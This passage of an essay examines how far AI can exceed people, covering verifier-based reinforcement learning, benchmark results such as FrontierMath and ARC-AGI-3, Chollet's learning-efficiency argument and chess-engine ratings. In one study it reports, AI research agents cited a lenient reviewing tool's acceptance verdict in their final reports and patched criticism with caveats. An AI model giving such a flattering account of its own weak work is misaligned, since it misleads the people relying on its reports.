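Developers now apply the loop to language models, which first learn to predict the next word in large amounts of text. For mathematics, developers collect problems with known answers. The model might write 64 solutions to one problem, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. For code, the program runs each solution against a set of tests. Training then makes the steps in correct solutions more likely and those in the others less likely.

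A model can learn from practice only on problems it already solves some of the time. If it solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, 64 attempts have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one correct solution to learn from. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, all 64 will almost certainly fail, and because they all score zero, the model has nothing to learn from. Earlier training on text therefore matters a great deal, since it makes a first success likely. AlphaZero can start from random moves without such preparation because it plays against itself, and one of the two sides usually wins.

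Jason Wei, an AI researcher who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku puzzle, for example, takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do, and some take far longer to check, such as a new diet that can be proposed in seconds but takes years to test. Wei's general rule, which he calls "verifier's law", holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

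He lists five properties that make a task checkable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The score shows how good a solution is, rather than only whether it passes.

People can make a task easier to check. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests takes a lot of work, but only once, and after that a computer can check any number of attempts with almost no additional work. Much of the human work of training AI goes into this kind of preparation.

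Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which were easy to check. But as he notes, a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare against. He also overstates the relationship by calling it "proportional". Anyone can check the prime factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, yet nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer, and a wrong guess gives no hint about where to look next. Wei's exception for unsolvable tasks might cover this case, but then the law can be tested only if someone says in advance which tasks are solvable. He does make one testable forecast, that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

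### Hard mathematics and open-ended research

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. Its problems have definite answers that a program can check, and the hardest are in Tier 4. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI score on its 50 problems was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, and it later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. The technology news outlet QbitAI reported both scores in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

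The two percentages come from different sets of problems. Epoch's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes the correction of errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If Tier 4 had errors at about that rate, and every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, they could have hidden at most about 42 points of ability in 2025, which would still leave a gain of about 50 points in fourteen months. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, since developers also built larger models and let them think for longer, but they fit Wei's forecast well.

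AI research provides a good contrast because only parts of it are easy to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects in which AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as the speed of training a small language model. To test agents without such a measure, Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and further money for computing. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

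The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. The researchers had surveyed twelve of their collaborators beforehand. Of the eleven who answered this part, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring and settled on an approach after five. Both used less than half of their budget for the model. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Viet Nguyen, one of the human graders, objected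 that an agent had concluded that no signal of a certain kind could work after only a few had failed.

The sample is tiny. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced almost all of the same failures, so the choice of model probably doesn't fully explain them. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the study with newer models, including Opus 5, and those could do better.

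The results are what one would expect if checkable practice builds skill and other kinds of practice are scarce. Debugging is easy to check because the program either runs or doesn't. Researchers have no comparable test of whether an idea deserves another week of work. Practising whole projects is also expensive and slow. At six days and $3,000 per attempt, making as many attempts as AlphaZero made at chess would cost $132 billion and take more than 700,000 years if done one after another. A language model starts with far more knowledge than AlphaZero did and would need fewer attempts, but an expert would also need days to grade each one.

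The study cannot prove this explanation. Long projects are hard for other reasons too, such as the need to keep track of time, which the agents also did poorly.

### Whether practice at one task helps with others

If practice improved AI only at the tasks it practiced, AI would become superhuman at tasks whose answers can be checked and remain mediocre at others. If the gains carried over to other fields, developers could train AI on mathematics and code and also make it better at law and science.

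Human experts give limited grounds for optimism that practice at one task will improve performance at others. Kahneman and Klein report an estimate that chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces at sight, and knowing them offers little obvious help outside chess. Even within a single job, skill at one part often fails to carry over to another. Auditors may be expert at checking unpaid invoices and poor at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule.

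Language models have a better chance of transfer than AlphaZero did, because the same network handles every subject, and there is clear evidence that they transfer skills over short distances. A good score on FrontierMath requires a model to solve problems it hasn't practised, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues used general programming skill to deal with breakdowns that nobody had prepared them for. Wei gives AlphaEvolve as a case where the skill doesn't need to carry over to other problems, because the answer to the one being solved is valuable in itself. This Google system proposes many solutions to a problem, checks them and builds on the best. A typical problem is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones.

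Evidence of transfer between more distant subjects, such as from mathematics to legal advice, is harder to interpret. New models tend to beat their predecessors on many benchmarks at once, and Epoch AI combines such scores into a single index. This broad improvement could mean that the models have one underlying ability that improves everything. It could equally mean that developers improve many skills at the same time by using more text, larger networks and separate practice for each subject. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving extra mathematics practice to only one of two copies of a model, then comparing the copies on another subject.

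In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that a single scale of intelligence makes sense. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, and argue that any single score for it depends on an arbitrary choice of how much each kind of task counts. Suppose one system scores 95 in mathematics and 30 in research judgement, and another scores 60 in both. The first scores higher overall, 62.5 to 60, if both count equally, but the second scores higher, 60 to about 52, if judgement counts twice as much as mathematics.

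They call the likely result "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities that no person has, with mistakes that few people would make even in fields where the system excels. Silly mistakes are therefore weak evidence against a system's general ability, and high IQ scores are weak evidence for it. IQ scores may go along with other abilities in people, but that doesn't show that they do in AI systems.

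The argument about weights is correct, but it matters less when one system is better at everything, as when a new model beats an older one on every test, because every choice of weights then gives the same ranking. The problem is serious when comparing AI systems with people, whose strengths differ, and it means that "human-level AI" may never refer to a particular moment. Wei also expects a "jagged edge", because he thinks AI will be much better at tasks whose results are easy to check.

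### Learning from open-ended experience

David Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience in the world instead of from human writing and answer keys. A system that learns from people's examples may inherit their limits. AlphaZero had no examples, yet it discovered each of the 12 most popular human chess openings and went on to beat the strongest chess program of its day. In principle, an AI system could learn from real-world results as AlphaZero learned from the results of its games. For example, a system that advised farmers could learn from their harvests.

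Harvests measure real results, but they come only once a year and depend on the weather as well as on the advice. Most practical goals have some version of this problem. A simulation would give faster feedback, but the system would learn the simulation's mistakes too. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to machines as much as to people, so more experience will help only where it contains clues that the learner can connect to results.

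Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and computing power, doubts that developers can afford to scale up reinforcement learning much further, and expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. One reason to worry about the cost is that a right-or-wrong score gives the model at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took a second or a week, so each bit takes more computing power as tasks get longer. A model that learns from a 1,000-word article, by contrast, has about a thousand words to predict and can learn from every one.

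AlphaZero shows a way round this, at least in games. It learns from every search it runs as well as from the result of each game, because its network is trained to match the moves the search prefers. Developers can do something similar with a language model by letting it work on a problem for a long time, keeping the answers that pass a check, and training it to reach them more quickly. How much this helps is an empirical question, and the method only works where answers can be checked.

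AI reviewers might provide a training signal for open-ended work. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that human graders later found. It also buried the serious faults among minor ones. Another reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents that wrote the papers cited its verdict in their final reports. A model trained on that tool's verdicts would have learned to write bad papers. The stricter reviewer might reject good papers too, and the experiment couldn't rule this out because neither agent produced one.

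## Whether learning efficiency has an optimum that people are already near

AlphaZero needed 44 million games to master chess. Human masters play much worse, but they learned far more from each game. Chollet thinks "intelligence" should mean this kind of learning efficiency, and that able people already have nearly as much of it as anything could.

### The ratio and the ball

Chollet's 2019 paper turns its definition of intelligence into a formula. If we leave out the weights he gives to different tasks, the formula for one task is roughly:

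intelligence = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

He measures all three against the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the learner has before training, and experience is the share that the training data then supply. Generalisation difficulty is the share that a learner would still lack after finding the shortest program that fits the training examples. It rises as the tests differ more from those examples.

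Suppose the shortest program for a task is 100 bits long, and fitting the training examples leaves 40 bits unexplained. The difficulty is then 40/100 = 0.4. A learner that starts with 20 bits and needs 30 more from its data scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. If it needed 60 more bits instead, it would score 0.5. Chollet's imaginary lookup table, given unlimited training data for a game, scores close to zero because examples that cover every situation leave nothing to generalise.

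Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, since no program can find the shortest program in every case, so Chollet uses it as a guide to designing tests. He also explains the idea with an analogy in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, comparing skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to new places.

A ratio of this kind can have a maximum. Chollet builds on this point in posts from March 2026, reprinted by Noahpinion, that argue against the idea that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. He compares intelligence to a ball that is already nearly round, though he allows that clever individuals have not quite reached the limit. He treats the speed and memory of machines as separate from intelligence, and says people can mostly get these from tools.

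These posts make several claims, and some could be true while others are false. An optimum might exist even if people are far from it, and people might be close to it and still lack something that no tool supplies.

### A learner that nobody can beat by much

There are good theoretical reasons to think an optimum exists. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner, now known as Solomonoff induction, that predicts a sequence of bits. It starts with every program that could produce such a sequence and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit of length halves the weight. As it sees the sequence, it discards any program that gets a bit wrong. Its probability for the next bit is a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

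The total error of this learner has a limit, however long the sequence:

Σ_t (1 − q_t)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

Here q_t is the probability the learner gave to the bit that occurred at step t, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the data. If the data are partly random, the formula instead uses the gap between the learner's probability and the true one, K is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, and the limit applies to the expected total.

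The proof is short for data without randomness. The right program starts with a share of at least 2^(−K) of the total weight. Whenever the learner gives the actual bit a probability of q, the share of each program that predicted it correctly grows by a factor of at least 1/q. No share can exceed 1, so the product of these factors cannot exceed 2^K. When q is 1/2, the factor is 2, so this can happen at most K times, even in an endless sequence. The formula follows because ln(1/q) is always at least 2(1 − q)². For a 1,000-bit program, the total squared error can never exceed 347.

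Solomonoff's ideal learner is optimal in the sense that any computable predictor's total advantage over it, measured in bits of surprise, is at most about the length of that predictor's program. Other predictors can still do better on particular data.

A doctor who wants to predict whether a drug will work might have about a million candidate rules and get one yes-or-no answer from each patient. Nineteen answers can distinguish at most 524,288 rules, so no learner could be sure of finding the right one with fewer than 20 patients. A doctor who needed 22 would be close to the optimum.

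None of this shows how close people are to the optimum. Solomonoff's learner is uncomputable, so nobody can run it and compare. The theorem also allows a great deal of error when the world is complicated. Suppose the shortest description of everything a child learns by the age of 20 were a billion bits long. The theorem would then limit total squared error to 347 million, but the child is awake for only about 420 million seconds. A learner that made one yes/no forecast a second could be badly wrong almost every time and still stay within that limit.

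Solomonoff's learner also has unlimited computing power. A brain has limited resources and has to decide quickly, so people could be close to the best that anything could do under those constraints and still be far from the ideal.

### Near the optimum for which problems

The blogger Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, accepts that people are near the optimum at learning from few examples, but only for the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. People can hold about seven items in mind at once. Towell thinks this limit forces them to simplify, and that it suited tasks such as keeping track of a few people or combining a few steps of tool use. He says people are far from the optimum on problems with a different structure.

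He claims that the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees this, but it guarantees nothing about problems that have a pattern. Chess, which Goldfeder and colleagues use in their case against human generality, is better evidence.

Solomonoff's learner avoids part of this objection because it does well in any world that a program can generate. It still has to start from some programming language, and changing the language can lengthen every program by up to a fixed number of bits. A difference of 1,000 bits would hardly affect a learner with a million examples, but it could leave a learner with three examples badly wrong. Chollet cares most about learning from a few examples, where the optimum depends most on what the learner assumes at the start. So the claim that people are near the optimum needs to specify the tasks, since people could be close to it at puzzles about moving objects and far from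 it at working out how genes regulate one another.

### What a notebook does not add

Towell's stronger objection is that tools don't remove the limit on how much a person can think about at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only seven or so at a time. There are about 1.5 quadrillion ways to choose seven variables from 500, and a pattern that involves more than seven together might not show up in any of those groups.

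Such patterns exist. For example, if a drug works only for patients who answer yes to an even number of 30 questions, someone who knows 29 of a patient's answers still has only a 50 per cent chance of predicting correctly whether it will work. But anyone who knows the rule can apply it by going through all 30 answers one at a time and keeping a tally. Working through a problem in small steps loses nothing if a short note can hold everything needed for the later steps, but it becomes unworkable if the note has to be enormous.

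Towell's test case is predicting protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and every part of the chain can affect where the others end up. A chain of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs. AlphaFold keeps a set of numbers for every pair and revises them all repeatedly. The revisions take into account, for example, that if one amino acid is close to a second, and the second is close to a third, the first and third cannot be far apart. Towell says that people failed to predict protein structures for decades, even with supercomputers, because the problem is too large for human working memory.

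That is probably right in practice, but he goes too far when he says that nobody can break the problem into pieces. A computer runs AlphaFold as a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A person could in principle do them on paper, but it would take longer than a lifetime.

Chollet could reply that people built AlphaFold and now use it as a tool. If "tools" includes programs like AlphaFold, he is right that tools make up the difference, but an AI of any ability could then count as a tool, so his claim would rule out very little. If he means notebooks, calculators and databases, protein structure prediction is evidence against his claim. Smith makes the related point that colleagues can divide up work but have to explain what they notice to each other, and some patterns may be too diffuse to put into words.

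AlphaFold is poor evidence about learning efficiency, though, because it surpassed human skill by using a great deal of data, as AlphaZero did. DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century. AlphaFold's success therefore undermines Chollet's remark about tools but not his claim about the ball.

Towell also suggests that hunches show how much the conscious mind misses. A mechanic may sense that an engine is about to fail and be unable to say why, because the brain has unconsciously found a pattern too complex for conscious thought. But this also shows that the seven-item limit applies mainly to deliberate reasoning. The nurses who spot infections before blood tests detect them are using patterns they may never have put into words.

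### What evolution could not afford

Another reply to Chollet is that the human brain stopped growing for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy, and a baby's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis. Each person also has to learn everything from scratch within a few decades, and most of that knowledge is lost when they die. An AI system can use thousands of times the brain's 20 watts, its size isn't limited by childbirth, and it can be copied along with everything it has learned.

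The counter-argument is that evolution could have widened hips and lengthened childhoods, and would have done so if more intelligence had been much of an advantage. Yet human brains reached roughly their present size long before farming began, and Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large as ours, died out. On this view, extra intelligence was already bringing diminishing returns.

Natural selection stops improving learning when further improvement would reduce the number of surviving children as much as it increased it, and this can happen while substantial gains in learning are still possible. Suppose a slightly larger brain would make people 5 per cent better at learning, which would lead to 1 per cent more surviving children, while the extra food and riskier births would lead to 2 per cent fewer. Natural selection would then select against the larger brain, even though it would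 learn better. Better learning was also favoured only to the extent that it helped small bands of hunter-gatherers raise children, and the ability to discover quantum mechanics would have helped very little with that 100,000 years ago.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also argued that people are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to build a technological civilisation, rather than the maximum possible, because they built one very soon, by evolutionary standards, after they became able to.

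Chollet can answer much of this, because energy and skull size mostly restrict how fast a brain works and how much it stores, which he already distinguishes from intelligence. A short life may even have favored efficient learning, since an animal with few chances to learn benefits greatly from learning quickly. Learning efficiency may be what evolution selected for most strongly. But it is also plausible that a better way of learning needed more connections than the body could supply with energy. The argument from evolution does show that brain size is no guide to the limits of intelligence, but we can't use it to estimate how much more efficient learning could become.

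### The tests Chollet offers

Chollet has also proposed a measurement, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Now called ARC-AGI, it is a series of benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he set up with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop. Each task is new to the solver and relies only on knowledge that nearly everyone has early in life, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide.

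In ARC-AGI-1 (2019), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has the same format, but its tasks combine several rules. People take about 30 seconds on a typical ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on a typical ARC-AGI-2 task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions.

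People do well on these tests but not perfectly. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports an independent study in which 1,729 crowd-workers solved 64 per cent of one public set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives an average of 60 per cent for ordinary people on ARC-AGI-2.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human result | 64% (crowd-workers, public set) | 60% (average) | at least 2 of 10 testers finished every game |
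| Early AI result | about 20% (2020) | 3% (April 2025) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| Best AI result by late November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The last row comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page. Progress on the first test was slow for years and then sudden. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times the computing power. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reprinted, Chollet called this a surprising jump and pointed out that GPT-4o had scored only 5 per cent that year.

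The foundation doubts that later scores on the first two tests measure learning efficiency. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct ones, until hardly any puzzle is unfamiliar. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which received ARC tasks as grids of numbers. Its reasoning referred to the numbers by the colours ARC assigns to them, though its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Some of the model's skill had probably come from training on ARC-like data, which Chollet calls buying skill.

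### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure learning more directly. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. Most of the games are private, and the foundation made them different from the public games so that practising on the public ones would help less.

The score for each level compares the number of moves by the AI, a, with a human baseline, h:

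score = (h/a)²

Ten members of the public try each game. The baseline for each level is the number of moves taken by the middle performer among those who completed it. If the baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the last is worth a third of the total. A cap keeps an AI from earning much extra by beating the baseline. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the previous year's contest, equates efficiency in moves with learning efficiency.

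In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 55 private games with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and manages what it remembers. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used features designed by OpenAI to keep Astra's internal reasoning from one request to the next and to summarise long histories. The results are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

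| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score at the highest reasoning setting | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Score with reasoning set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many reports compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent. That is still a very large gain in about two months.

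The adapter result is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment before. In the Standard harness, the model is more like someone who forgets their reasoning after every move and has to rely on a notebook.

This makes the two results an unplanned experiment on Chollet's remark about tools. At the same setting, the model scored 62.7 per cent with a notebook and 98.6 per cent when it kept its train of thought. Astra's notes were detailed, with a shorthand it invented for positions and plans, but they did not replace the memory it had lost. The experiment is imperfect, because the harnesses differ in more than one way and OpenAI may have trained Astra to work with its own features. But if memory matters this much to learning efficiency, Chollet can't easily treat it as an accessory to intelligence.

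### Whether people turned out to be near the limit

With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Taken at face value, this means that the typical tested person needs at least about twice as many moves on these games as the best possible learner would, so they are not within 10 per cent of the optimum.

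There are good reasons not to take it quite at face value. The testers got $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer moves, so they had little reason to stop and think before pressing a key. Astra can think for any length of time without using a move. Chollet's claim was also about clever people, while the baseline is the median among members of the public who finished the level.

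A factor of two is also fairly modest. It is far smaller than the gap between people and chimpanzees that Yudkowsky has in mind, and Chollet could compare it to the last stage of rounding a ball. The foundation had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. Instead, it found something closer to an on-off pattern, in which a leading model either fails to understand a game or plays it with roughly human efficiency. That fits the idea of a common limit that people and machines both approach. The benchmark score cannot settle this, because it stops at 100 per cent. A better test would compare Astra's moves, level by level, with the foundation's estimates of the fewest moves a player needs once they know the rules. If Astra is close to those estimates, neither people nor machines could do much better on these games.

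Chollet could also reject the measurement. His formula divides by everything the learner already knew, and Astra had already been trained on an enormous amount of text and code. The ARC-AGI-3 score is not adjusted for this. The benchmark limits the advantage by using only elementary knowledge, but a model that has practised on thousands of other puzzle games would still bring useful habits to a new one. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines how well a system does on ARC-AGI-3. If so, developers could raise a system's score by teaching it to read the grids better, without making it learn faster.

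People are still far more efficient than Astra when measured by cost, though Chollet's definition doesn't use that measure. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus the bonus for solving it. The energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. This restriction also matters for Chollet's claim, because the games test people on the knowledge that evolution and early childhood gave them, where they should be closest to any optimum. Even there, a machine has already needed only half as many moves as they did. The gap could be much larger on problems that suit human minds less well, such as protein structure, but nobody has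 compared the learning efficiency of people and machines there on equal terms.

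## How far above the best human a system can go at one task

Chollet's proposed optimum would limit how quickly a learner gains skill, but not the level of skill it can eventually reach, which depends on the task. Games are useful for studying this second limit because mathematicians know the exact ceiling for some of them.

### Games with and without a known ceiling

In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw. Most children soon learn to play without mistakes, and no system, however intelligent, could do better than draw against a child who does.

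Draughts (checkers) also has a known ceiling, though finding it took far more work. In 2007, after running computers on the problem on and off since 1989, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his team proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the proof needed only about 10¹⁴ calculations because it could skip positions that a player can always avoid. A program that follows the proof cannot lose, but it would not have been far better than the best human, Marion Tinsley, who lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 1992 he beat an earlier version of Schaeffer's program by four wins to two, with 33 draws.

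Nobody has solved chess, which has more than 10⁴⁴ possible positions, or Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, but nobody has proved how a perfectly played game would end from the starting position, though most experts expect a draw.

### How far ahead the engines are

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings, D, gives the share of the points that the stronger player should expect to score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half:

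expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

When the ratings are equal, D is 0 and the formula gives 1/2. A lead of 100 points gives 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 10/11, or 91 per cent.

According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen led the world list in December 2026 with 2,804, his lowest rating since 2010. The strongest chess program, or engine, is probably Stockfish. Pohl (2026), who runs long matches between engines, rates its latest release, Stockfish 19, at 3,905. By the formula, a lead of 1,101 points means that Carlsen would score 0.18 per cent, or one draw in about 280 games.

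That figure is less exact than it looks. Engines on such lists play only each other, so whoever runs the list decides where to set its scale. Pohl chose to fix Stockfish 19 at 3,905, and he calls his numbers "Celo" to warn readers that they are not human ratings. A volunteer group called CCRL keeps several lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 on one and 3,829 on another, a difference of 264 points. The two lists use different versions of chess with shuffled starting positions.

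A time handicap gives a better idea of the gap. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could play evenly against the human champion while using a thousandth of the champion's time. In a classical game, where a player has about three minutes per move, the engine would get about 0.18 seconds. The estimate did not come from a match, but Stockfish has become considerably stronger since.

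Go programs have an even larger rated lead. DeepMind's 2017 ratings put AlphaGo Zero 1,446 points above the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. But in 2023 a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a leading Go program. He used a strategy that other researchers' software had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. A rating measures average results against the opponents a program has met, so a program can be rated far above every human and still be far from perfect play.

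### How close engines are to perfect chess

Perfect play sets an upper limit on chess ratings, as the computer scientist Edward Felten argues in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Suppose Alice makes a mistake on one move in a hundred and plays about 50 moves per game. She then plays roughly half her games without a mistake. She should break even in those games against a perfect opponent, so she would score 25 per cent even if she lost all the others. By the Elo formula, she is at most about 200 points below a perfect player.

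Felten quotes an estimate, based on Ken Regan's research into how often engines err, that perfect chess play would rate about 3,600. He put Stockfish at around 3,400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500. Engines had been gaining about 50 points a year, so he predicted that progress would flatten within a few years.

Stockfish's 3,905 comes from a different scale, so it doesn't mean the engine has overtaken perfect play, which is impossible. Changes within a single list are more informative. On Pohl's list, Stockfish 16, from June 2023, is at 3,811, so the gain since then is about 30 points a year, which is slower than before.

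Pohl also starts his games from openings that favour one side, to get fewer draws. Even so, of the 27,000 games involving Stockfish 19, White won 36.4 per cent, Black won only 40 games, and the rest were draws. His ratings therefore mostly show how well an engine exploits an advantage from the opening, or defends when its opponent has one. From the normal starting position, the best engines draw nearly all their games against each other, so Felten was roughly right about ordinary chess. If perfect play leads to a draw, an engine that always draws has reached the ceiling for results, though it might still miss chances to beat a weaker opponent.

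### What a doubling of computing power buys

Engines get stronger with more computing power, because they can look further ahead. Three rough calculations suggest how much stronger.

In an earlier post in the Princeton CITP series, Felten pointed out that engine ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. If computing power doubled every 18 months, as he assumed, a gain of 50 points a year equals 75 points per doubling. But programmers were improving the algorithms about as fast, so each doubling of the two combined added only about half as many points.

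Stockfish's thousandfold time handicap gives a higher figure, about 68 rating points per doubling of time. Stockfish 11's developers put it 150 points above the version that lost to AlphaZero, which makes it about 3,550 on Felten's figure. Carlsen's rating then was about 2,870, so the handicap, which is about ten doublings, made up for about 680 points. This calculation mixes engine and human ratings, so it is only a rough guide.

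The third calculation avoids human ratings. Stockfish's developers report that version 17 can match the quality of version 14 at least six times faster. A sixfold speedup is about 2.6 doublings. Two of the three major releases since version 14 added a total of 96 points, or about 37 points per doubling of speed, before counting the remaining release.

A doubling is therefore probably worth between 40 and 70 points, and less at high levels, where draws are more common. A post in the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* claims that gains from longer thinking time stop shrinking if only wins and losses count.

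Suppose each doubling adds 60 points, and the improved engine plays against its old self.

| Computing power | 1 | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating gain | 0 | 60 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Points won for each point lost | 1 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Expected score | 50% | 59% | 85% | 97% | 99.9% |

Every row describes the same engine. Its rating rises by the same amount with each doubling of computing power, which looks like steady progress. But each further 60 rating points takes twice as much additional computing power as the last, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. The expected score levels off just below 100 per cent, like a bounded gain, yet the ratio of points won to points lost grows without limit, roughly as the square root of computing power.

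Felten discusses a version of that third row, which he calls ExpElo, and agrees that it predicts results exactly as well as ordinary Elo. He still prefers Elo as a measure of skill because chess federations divide players into classes of equal width on the Elo scale. A reader replied that chess results only put players in order, so any spacing between them is arbitrary. The reader's argument is stronger, at least for chess. Someone betting on a match should care about the expected score, while someone paying for the computers should care about the cost.

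The choice of scale matters in practice. Stockfish's developers report two measures of how each release performs against the previous one. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with the players swapping colours.

| New release | Rating gain | Game pairs won for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 18 | up to 46 | 4 |
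| Stockfish 19 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

Rating gains have hardly slowed, but each release beats its predecessor by a smaller margin in game pairs than the release before it did. Both trends are imprecise because the figures come from different tests, and most are the best of several results.

General AI progress has the same problem. The EA Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, which has risen in roughly a straight line, with the "time horizons" estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing, and time horizons have grown exponentially. The post argues that a time horizon is roughly 10 to the power of some multiple of the model's total score on METR's tasks, so much of the difference between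 the two graphs comes from the choice of units. If ability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been bigger than all previous AI progress.

### Problems that grow faster than computers

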